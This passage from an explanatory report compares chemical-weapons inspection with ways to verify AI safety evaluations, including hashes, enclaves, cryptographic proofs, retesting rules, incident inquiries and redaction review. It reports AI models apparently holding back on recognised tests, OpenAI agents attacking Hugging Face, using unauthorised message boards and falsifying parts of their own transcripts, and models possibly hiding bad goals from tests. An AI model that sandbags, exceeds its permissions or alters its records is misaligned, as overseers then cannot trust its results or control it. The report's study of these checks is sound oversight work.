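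Removing the pattern could change the model's answers for other reasons, because the pattern may also be involved in caution or concentration. As a check, evaluators can subtract a random pattern of the same size. If the model recognises tests in more than one way, removing a single pattern would leave some of the effect in place.

### Norbeck's second re-run

After the visit, Norbeck's evaluator still cannot fully explain why the model does better on the new tasks than on Norbeck's. The broken search tool and the 40 tasks in the safety-training data account for only part of the difference. The model may also recognise Norbeck's tasks as a test, since they all follow the same exam-like format.

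The two sides rent an enclave from a cloud company that neither owns. Norbeck loads the model, and the evaluator loads its own 200 tasks and the 460 Norbeck tasks that were not in the training data. They agree in advance to combine the results if the model scores similarly on both sets. A grading program marks the answers inside the enclave, and the biologists check a random sample of them.

| Tasks | Pattern removed | Solved | Score |
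|---|---|---|---|
| Norbeck's 460 | Random | 108 | 23% |
| Norbeck's 460 | Recognition of tests | 126 | 27% |
| Evaluator's 200 | None (the original re-run) | 60 | 30% |
| Evaluator's 200 | Recognition of tests | 61 | 31% |

The model had previously solved 107 of Norbeck's tasks, and removing the random pattern makes almost no difference to that result. With the recognition pattern removed instead, it solves 26 tasks that it failed in the random run and fails eight that it solved. If the recognition pattern had no effect, chance would produce a split that uneven only about three times in 1,000. The model therefore seems to have been holding back slightly on Norbeck's tasks, but it shows no sign of doing so on the evaluator's tasks.

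With the pattern removed, the two sets give similar scores, so the evaluator combines them. The model solved 187 of 660 tasks, or 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 32%. Unlike the first re-run, this one can rule out that the model reached Norbeck's limit of 35%, provided that removing the pattern stopped the model from holding back.

The 1,120 runs would normally cost about $13,400, at $12 each. If the cost rose in line with the fivefold slowdown in Pour Demain's experiment, Norbeck would pay about $65,000.

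## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

The evaluator's score of 28% applies only to checkpoint N4-0914. If Norbeck serves its customers a different checkpoint, the evaluator doesn't know how that one would score. Chemical inspections have a similar limit, because a sample shows only what was in a tank when the inspectors took it. But an AI company can switch models by editing a settings file, whereas refilling a tank takes time and materials.

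### How the tested and released models come to differ

Most differences between the tested model and the one in use have honest causes. A company may continue training after a test, perhaps to fix a fault the test revealed. It may compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so it runs on fewer chips. It may also keep the same weights but change other parts of the system, such as the safeguards, the tools or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation).

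*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save money that customers would struggle to notice. A company could send requests to a smaller model at busy times, cut the model's reasoning short, drop the earlier part of a long conversation or reuse a stored answer to a similar question. Some of these are ordinary engineering if the company has disclosed them, but fraud if it has promised not to do them. A company could also deliberately submit a weak model to a test for dangerous capabilities and sell a stronger one.

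When independent testers evaluated Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's disclosed safeguards sent some of their prompts to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, every prompt was rerouted. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes another safeguard in the same model, which would silently degrade its behaviour if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. Anthropic had announced this second safeguard in the system card, but a tester could not tell from an answer whether it was active.

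### Committing to a model with a hash

The digital fingerprints, or hashes, that protected Norbeck's test records also work for models. SHA-256, a standard method for calculating hashes, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash or to reconstruct a model's weights from their hash alone.

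Norbeck can therefore publish the hash of N4-0914 before the test begins. If a dispute arises a year later, an arbitrator can use Norbeck's own machine to run SHA-256 on the file that Norbeck presents as N4-0914, and check whether the 64 characters match the published hash. The arbitrator never needs to see the weights. Neither side can change the published hash unnoticed, so it works rather like the portion of a chemical sample that the inspectors and their hosts keep in joint custody.

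Short files such as system prompts need more care, because a competitor could hash thousands of likely prompts and look for a match. Norbeck should therefore add a long random number to the prompt before hashing it.

A hash has four main gaps:

- It does not show which model is running. Norbeck could keep the committed file in storage and serve customers from another.
- It cannot measure the size of a change. Altering one weight in a billion produces a hash as different as replacing the whole model, and so does saving the same weights in a new file format.
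- It covers only the files that went into it. A hash of Fable 5's weights would have stayed the same while the safeguards sent prompts to Opus 4.8.
- It leaves out how the company chose the checkpoint. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that when a company runs the same tests on many snapshots and trains until most of them pass, the released model is bound to pass, whether or not it is safe.

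Norbeck can close the third gap by hashing a full list of what it serves, including the weights, number format, system prompt, safeguards and tools. It can reduce the fourth by publishing a hash for every checkpoint it submits to the test, including those that fail. Closing the first gap requires evidence from the machines that answer customers.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed using secure enclaves to connect a test result to the model that customers later use. Their method has three steps:

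1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the enclave, the company loads it into one that compresses it. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. **Audit.** The company loads the model into a fresh enclave, and the auditor loads the questions and scoring code. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall result and signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, questions and code.
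3. **Use.** An enclave that serves customers fetches these statements and stops if the company loads a model with the wrong hash. It sends each reply with a signed statement that names the model and its audit result.

The enclaves post the statements from the first two steps in a public log. Anyone can then look up which model got a score, and a customer who gets a dangerous answer can prove to a regulator that the audited model produced it. The system would also catch honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version.

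The Cambridge team tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in an Amazon enclave without AI chips. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: a multiple-choice test (MMLU), a summarisation test, and a test of responses to toxic and rule-breaking prompts (ToxicChat).

The enclave produced about two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the AI chip, but that ratio matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens were $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the AI chip, a ratio of about 48. Pour Demain's experiment with GLM-5.1 showed that newer hardware has removed most of this penalty for ordinary use.

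Compression is a more lasting concern. In three runs, the compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU, while the original scored 58.9%. The method lets a company audit the compressed model and serve the original, on the grounds that the two are close enough. If the audit tests for dangerous abilities, using the compressed model would understate what the model in use can do.

Users also have to trust the maker of the enclave, in this case Amazon. The company and auditor could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware, so that users could choose which maker to trust. But each extra enclave would also hold the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one enclave could leak them.

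### Proving a result with mathematics alone

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The company's computer treats each intermediate number in the model's calculation as a point on a curve. One false number produces a different curve, and two different curves of this kind can cross at only a limited number of points. The checker picks a point at random and tests whether the company's curve has the right value there. If the true and false curves cross at no more than 1,000 points and the checker chooses from a trillion, a false calculation has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. Random masking keeps the tested values from revealing the weights.

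*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to test results. The company proves that its model produced each answer, attaches a hash of the weights and bundles the proofs. A further proof can reveal only the final score, keeping the answers hidden so that nobody can train a copycat model on them. Later, a customer or auditor can pick any reply and challenge the company to prove that the same weights produced it. The method worked on image classifiers and a very small language model, which needed a separate proof for every token.

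Proofs for larger language models were still slow after that. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

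In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners cut that to about nine seconds with a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

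- One H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once per model, and covers about 16 million requests.
- Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.
- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

The speed depends partly on how little each proof covers. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but less strictly. Solberg's own system proves whole replies, and took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 such proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

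Both systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the original. Their mathematics requires whole numbers, whereas companies run models with rounded decimals. The top token differed between FlashProve's whole-number copy of Maverick and the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A company would have to serve customers the whole-number copy for its proofs to cover the exact model they use.

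Song tries to avoid this by proving that random samples of the calculation the company actually ran are correct, within a tolerance for rounding. So far the full method has worked only on small models. With the default settings, a company could get nearly half of the computation wrong and still pass, so the method can catch a company that replaces the whole model but not one that takes shortcuts in a third of the work.

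*Towards Verifiable AI* describes another sampling method, which takes milliseconds but discloses some of the weights with each proof.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a safety evaluation. The company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. But the company sees the questions, so the auditor can use them only once.

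Norbeck could not yet prove its pathogen test this way because its model searches the web, which soon takes it past 1,024 tokens. Even if length were no obstacle, proving 500 attempts that each cost $12 to run would cost roughly $430,000 to $560,000 at FlashProve's overhead. Random challenges are much cheaper. If Norbeck were secretly using another model for 5% of short requests, proofs of 59 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution. One H100 could produce those proofs in about nine minutes.

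### Hardware that keeps a record during training

A proof made after training cannot show how a company got from the tested checkpoint to the released one. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. The second processor would monitor all data entering and leaving the chip and sign statements about it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing key.

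Such chips could record a hash of each checkpoint and run a test at set points during training. A company could then prove, for example, that its released model was the tested model with two more days of training, without revealing the training data. The chips could also stop training if a test score passed a limit.

In April 2025 this was a proposal with several unsolved technical problems. Enclaves already provided some of the encryption and signing, but engineers still had to develop both a case that could resist a determined government and a supply chain that rival countries would trust. Petrie and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how to stop a company from training its model to do badly on the tests.

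| Method | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | A file shown later is the one the company committed to | Whoever checks which file is running | Very low | Ready |
| Attestable audit | Which model earned a score and wrote a reply | The chip's maker and whoever controls the building | About 48 times an AI chip's cost in the 2025 prototype; far less with newer enclaves | Small prototype; larger models have run in enclaves |
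| Zero-knowledge proof | A whole-number copy of the committed model produced a given token | The cryptography and the checking software | 72–94 times normal chip time | Prototype for short texts |
| Full proof without secrecy | The same, for every token of a reply | The same | 41–50 times normal computing time | Prototype for open models |
| Guarantee processor | How a company trained and tested a model | The device's designers and supply chain | Unknown | Proposal |

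For a company like Norbeck, the most practical choice today is to publish a hash and have an enclave check it. Once zero-knowledge proofs can handle longer texts, they would be better where nobody trusts the chipmaker.

### When Norbeck has to test again

A week after the last test, Norbeck fine-tunes N4-0914 on 30,000 conversations with laboratory customers about their equipment. The hash of the new checkpoint, N4-1012, does not match the published hash, so the enclave will not serve it under the old result. Norbeck thinks a full re-test is excessive for such a small change, but the evaluator points out that what the model learned about laboratory equipment could help with planning dangerous experiments.

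Testing every update in full would discourage Norbeck from fixing faults quickly. If small updates needed no test, Norbeck could make ten of them and end up with a very different model. The two sides therefore agree on a rule that compares each new version with the last *fully* tested one:

| Change since the last full test | What Norbeck must do before release |
|---|---|
| None; all hashes match | Nothing |
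| Safeguards only | Repeat the safeguard tests |
| Weights, number format or system prompt | Run a short test of 200 tasks |
| New tools, more attempts or more reasoning time | Run the full test |
| Training that adds more than 1% to the original computation, or six months since the last full test | Run the full test |

The 1% and six-month figures are judgements that the two sides should revise with experience. Norbeck must announce each change at least five days before release, the same notice that the CWC requires for additions to a plant's yearly plans. For an urgent safety fix, Norbeck may release first and test within a week.

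The short test triggers a full test if the model's score has risen by more than half the distance between its last full score and the limit. Norbeck's model scored 28% and its limit is 35%, so a gain of seven tasks out of 200 triggers a full test. If about 20 answers change by chance between runs, an unchanged model would trigger a full test about 7% of the time. A model that had reached the limit would trigger one about 90% of the time.

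The evaluator runs N4-1012 in the enclave on the same 200 secret tasks that the old checkpoint attempted. N4-1012 solves 15 tasks that the old checkpoint failed and fails five that the old checkpoint solved, a net gain of ten, so Norbeck has to pay for the full test. That test costs $8,400 and uses 700 fresh tasks, of which the model solves 217, or 31%. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval (about 28% to 34%) is just below the limit, so Norbeck may release the model under its new hash.

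The next update will face a stricter trigger of four tasks, because the model is now closer to the limit. Chance alone would set off this trigger about one time in five, so Norbeck may prefer to combine its small changes into one update and go straight to a full test.

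## Investigating suspected undeclared models or tests

So far Norbeck's evaluator has checked only what Norbeck declared. If Norbeck had trained a second, undeclared model, the evaluator could have confirmed every entry on the form without learning that the model existed. To find an omission, an investigator needs a lead from outside the declaration, such as a witness or an unexplained bill, and the right to follow it to places the company never declared.

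The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention expected this problem and gave governments two tools beyond routine inspections: clarification requests and challenge inspections.

### From a question to a challenge

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that doubts another member's compliance can ask it for an explanation, directly or through the Executive Council, and the other government has 10 days to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can ask for further explanation. It can also have a group of experts examine the evidence, according to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Trapp, a chemist, advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked for the OPCW.

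The treaty encourages governments to try clarification first but does not require it. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The Verification Annex sets a tight timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of receiving the request | The Executive Council may block the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before inspectors land | The OPCW tells the accused government which site they will inspect |
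| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 36 hours of landing | The host brings the inspectors to the site |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The host lets them inside the perimeter |
| Up to 84 hours after that, unless the host agrees to more | The inspectors work under managed access |

The accuser draws the perimeter on a map. The host can propose a different one, and the two sides have up to 72 hours at the site to agree. Up to five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. During that time, inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people or their private cars.

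The blocking rule strongly favours the accuser. The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so blocking takes 31 votes, and an abstention helps the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, under Section 307 of the 1998 implementation act. There is no public record of a president using this power, but it weakens any American demand to inspect others.

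### Why nobody has asked for one

As of late 2026, more than 29 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. By March 2026, even allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war had led only to talks between the governments concerned. That month, the director-general told the OPCW's Executive Council that the organization had no authority to act on its own initiative.

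One explanation is fear of retaliation. In October 2021, 45 governments used a clarification request to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with questions for some of those governments, which said it had not answered theirs. After a challenge inspection, the accused state could demand to enter the accuser's military laboratories, which would burden the accuser far more than a list of questions.

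Weak intelligence is another. A government may be fairly sure that a weapons programme exists but not know which building it is in, and searching the wrong one would appear to clear the suspect. In November 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW publicly accused Iran of failing to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs (The Algemeiner, *US Ambassador*, 2018). The United States did not follow this with a challenge. It may have lacked a precise location, or had one and not wanted to reveal how it knew.

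Using the procedure has probably become politically harder over time. Because nobody has ever used it, the first request would look like an extraordinary accusation. Governments also have gentler options. Trapp describes how the OPCW used informal clarification and technical help to deal with many early failures to carry out the treaty, and thinks this worked well until the war in Syria.

Poor intelligence and the serious political consequences of making a challenge seem to explain the record better than deterrence does. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some governments from cheating, and such a success would leave no evidence, but it did not deter Syria. The threat also works only if potential cheats believe that someone will carry it out, which becomes harder to believe each year.

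### What Syria left out

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Other countries destroyed the chemicals, and the OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

From 2014, a special OPCW team compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and kept finding gaps. Syria amended the declaration 17 times by 2021. One of the remaining questions was how much nerve agent one production facility had made, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN, Western Countries*. Syria maintained that the facility had never produced chemical weapons.

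Evidence also came from the battlefield. In 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile was gone. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or started making it again. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the consultations stopped.

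*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection after the Douma attack in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection would have been less dangerous, and Russia could not have blocked it alone. But it might not have found much. When Syria joined the convention, the Executive Council had already given inspectors the right to visit almost any site that a member state linked to the weapons programme. The inspectors' main problem was that the Syrian government controlled the witnesses, documents and roads.

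That government fell in December 2024. The inspectors' legal powers stayed the same, but the new authorities wanted the inspections to succeed. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of over 100 additional suspected locations, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They took samples, questioned experts from the old programme and received dozens of boxes of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

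That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such destruction since 2014. By October Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents, as Jeles (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*.

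Even willing hosts could not give the inspectors everything. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old programme described 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to keep them in place, but both sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

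Unexploded bombs make other sites dangerous to enter, a representative of the mine-clearance charity HALO Trust told the Security Council (Rev transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). By late May the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 problems it had raised with the declaration since 2014. With access, inspectors found weapons that they had not uncovered through 12 years of questions, but they could not recover evidence that had already disappeared.

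### What could start an inquiry at an AI company

Undeclared AI models and tests leave less behind than buried barrels do, so an inquiry depends on getting a lead early.

Incident reports are one source of evidence. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many serious warning signs would not meet that standard, and a company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed.

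Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but hasn't disclosed. An employee may know a model's internal name and the date of a test. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to see a hidden result might not qualify. The law should cover anyone at the company, including contractors. Employees can be mistaken or have a grudge, so the evaluator should look for a matching record before drawing a conclusion.

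Hidden training is much easier to detect from computing records than hidden tests are. If an H100 chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Cloud companies and electricity suppliers would have records of that much computing, although a large developer might pass it off as work for customers. A test like Norbeck's costs about $6,000, which would be too little to notice in a bill of several million dollars.

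The last source of leads is a contradiction between results. A re-run may differ from the declared score by more than chance allows, or a model in ordinary use may do something its tests suggested it couldn't do. Most will have ordinary explanations, such as a broken search tool, but they are the only leads an evaluator can produce without help from anyone inside the company.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

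When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public learned of OpenAI's failures only because the agents attacked another company. If they had damaged only OpenAI's systems, an outside inquiry would have been much less likely.

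On 28 July, METR (2026) published a proposal for investigating such incidents. Companies would log them systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would try to find out what the agents did, whether they deceived people or colluded, which parts of training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would work.

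The next day METR agreed to investigate for OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. The table compares the access they got with METR's proposal.

| METR's proposal | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents; OpenAI had locked away the internal model behind the rest, even from its own researchers |
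| See complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data | Nothing; the causes in training were outside the agreed scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site, in three visits |

OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete. The investigators discovered this by checking the transcripts against a copy of the message board, a method that would be useful in any inquiry. They picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. For 15 messages about the attack, they found the author in only three cases. OpenAI found six when it searched more thoroughly, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts contained about 30% of the agents' activity.

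METR had asked for broader data after the first visit, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because collecting more would take time. The investigators then wrote in their draft that they might have missed important events. OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a search simple enough for the investigators to understand. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably traced another six to the right agent. They could not force OpenAI to hand over data, but the prospect of a published warning that the evidence was incomplete may have helped persuade OpenAI to do so.

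The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. They worked on its premises and apparently in its accounts, since OpenAI had to send them their own unfinished draft after the first visit. The transcripts were too long to read, so they analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits. Some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model's analysis was deceptive, but was not confident that it would have detected deception. Checking the analysis with another company's model would have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. Investigators could avoid that by running an openly available model on OpenAI's machines and comparing the two models' analyses of a sample of the transcripts.

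Some evidence had been lost on 6 July. While fixing an earlier security problem, OpenAI had replaced the system where agents were leaving messages, which erased the messages. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were only minor, obvious experiments, but a model that can alter its own records makes an inquiry harder, a problem chemical inspectors don't face. Companies should keep a copy of these records where their models cannot reach it.

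OpenAI's limits on the investigation's scope mattered more than the missing transcripts. The investigators could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation excluded both, along with OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. OpenAI described its plans in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which METR did not see before publication. In it, OpenAI promises a stronger, centralised process for responding to incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

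METR praised OpenAI for admitting outsiders while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, and the access was generous for a voluntary arrangement. But a company that sets the dates and the questions can keep an investigation away from the worst events without withholding any files. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted companies to give a neutral party the access that American crash investigators get. The reader suggested that, if companies refused, the law should require this access for incidents above a set level of severity.

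### Triggers that need no accuser

The National Transportation Safety Board must by law investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so an airline under investigation has no reason to feel singled out, and nobody has to risk a relationship by requesting an inquiry. An automatic trigger for AI inquiries would remove the political risk that has probably kept governments from using challenge inspections.

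It would also produce false alarms. Suppose evaluators re-run 500 declared tests a year, and five of the declared scores are seriously wrong. An inquiry starts whenever a re-run score differs from the declared score by more than chance would usually allow. We assume that the strictness in the table's first row would catch four of the five wrong scores.

| Differences that start an inquiry | False alarms per year | Wrong scores caught, out of 5 | Share of inquiries that find a wrong score |
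|---|---|---|---|
| Those chance would produce 1 time in 20 | 25 | 4 | 14% |
| 1 time in 100 | 5 | 3 | 37% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 76% |

With the loosest trigger, evaluators would conduct 29 inquiries a year to find four problems. If each inquiry used as much computing as the one at OpenAI, the credits alone would cost about $12 million. The strictest trigger would cost little but miss most of the wrong scores.

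Evaluators can keep a low threshold for acting on suspicions if the first step is a question to the company instead of a visit. The company would have 10 days to explain, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would have to stop deleting relevant records immediately so that they are not lost, as the cylinders in Aleppo were. This step should resolve most false alarms. If the explanation failed, an inquiry would follow unless three-quarters of an independent panel voted to stop it. The company should not be able to narrow the inquiry's scope on its own.

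Incident triggers have a different weakness, because they can punish companies for being honest. METR acknowledged that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. American aviation regulators reduce a similar problem by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report within 10 days. An AI regulator could be lenient with companies that report incidents promptly and heavily fine those that hide them.

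### An unexplained bill at Norbeck

Norbeck has agreed that its cloud company will send the evaluator a signed total of Norbeck's computing every three months. The January total is 5.6 million chip-hours, but Norbeck's declared work accounts for only 5 million. The gap exceeds the agreed 5%, so the evaluator automatically sends Norbeck a question and Norbeck stops deleting records.

Norbeck replies within the 10 days. Its logs show that hardware faults forced it to repeat jobs totaling 450,000 chip-hours. Norbeck used the other 150,000 to improve N4-1012's programming ability through further training. Its engineers have used the resulting checkpoint, N4-1120, every day since late November. Norbeck assumed that a new version of a declared model needed no declaration until release, but the rules require a declaration before employees start using a model for regular work.

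Two evaluators spend two days on site searching the logs for every job that loaded N4-1120. They find that a Norbeck team ran the pathogen test on it in December and never declared the score, which was 168 out of 500 (34%). The team says it meant to repeat the test first. The score is just under Norbeck's limit of 35%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 38%, so the model does not pass. Norbeck has to declare both the model and the test, and its engineers go back to N4-1012 until a larger test settles whether N4-1120 passes.

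## Reporting findings and deciding what to redact

Norbeck's evaluator has read hazardous answers, found test tasks in the company's training data and traced an undeclared model. It must now tell the public whether Norbeck's safety claim is true without publishing anything that would help a competitor or a terrorist.

### How a chemical inspection ends

When OPCW inspectors hand over their preliminary findings at the end of a visit, a government representative countersigns them to show only that the government has seen them. Under Part II of the Verification Annex, the team then has 10 days to write a final report. The report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and it must describe how well the host cooperated. Dissenting inspectors can attach their own observations.

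The host government receives the final report immediately and can add written comments in an annex, but it cannot change the findings. The director-general must receive the report and comments within 30 days of the inspection. If the report contains uncertainties, or the host did not cooperate properly, the director-general asks the government to explain. If doubts remain, or the facts suggest a violation, the director-general must inform the Executive Council without delay.

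The OPCW normally classifies these reports as Protected, the middle of its three confidentiality levels, and gives other governments only general accounts of the results. The public gets little more than yearly totals. The final report of a challenge inspection, however, would go to every member state, and the OPCW publishes its reports on suspected chemical attacks, such as the one in Douma.

This secrecy suits routine chemical inspections fairly well because governments are their main audience. A government that doubts the result can question the other state or demand a challenge inspection. Customers, insurers and voters who want to know whether an AI model is safe can do neither, so if an evaluator reported only to the company and a regulator, most of its audience would learn nothing.

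Outsiders also need to see enough of the evidence behind a verdict to judge the reasoning. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. Two competent AI evaluators may read the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk is low, whereas two competent chemists analysing the same sample should agree on whether it contains sarin.

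### METR's four tests for a redaction

An evaluator can discuss redacted evidence without revealing it, as METR did in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. The company's report covered eight ways this might happen, including hidden weaknesses in code and tampering with the training data of future models. METR read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and judged the removals against four criteria.

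| Test | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, mostly about intellectual property |
| Justification | Do Anthropic's stated reasons fit? | Mostly. Anthropic labelled four passages as intellectual property, but one of them contained none and was only commercially sensitive. It labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added "operational security" |
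| Balance | Do Anthropic's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes for all five, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Did the removed text matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The label on the fourth passage matters because a reader who cannot see the text can judge the redaction only by its label. "Commercially sensitive" is also a much broader excuse than "intellectual property", since a company could apply it to almost anything embarrassing.

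For an outsider, the most useful test of a redaction is materiality, meaning how much the removed text affected the evaluator's conclusions. Readers can largely ignore the gaps if the text hardly mattered, but if it was decisive, they are relying on the evaluator's judgement and should know that.

All four tests apply only to text the company has marked as removed. Anthropic also told METR things privately that never appeared in its report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of them. The problem was more obvious in a different review two months later. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions to judge, yet it relied substantially on evidence that was not public. A company could therefore pass the four tests by writing a vague report with no redactions. METR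 (2026) found in its original review that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### What METR concluded about Opus 4.6

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR grades a problem in the reasoning as critical if it would overturn the main conclusion, and as significant if it adds real doubt to a claim without overturning that conclusion. It found significant issues but no critical ones.

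METR agreed with three of Anthropic's four key claims. It was uncertain about the other, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Those tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios that the model might recognise, and had missed minor misbehaviour that METR knew of.

METR also objected to how Anthropic reported a staff survey. The sabotage report stated that none of 16 employees believed the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally thought this likely, and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt. METR could notice the discrepancy without private access because Anthropic had published the original answers in the model's system card.

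METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator judging an unreleased model would not have that evidence.

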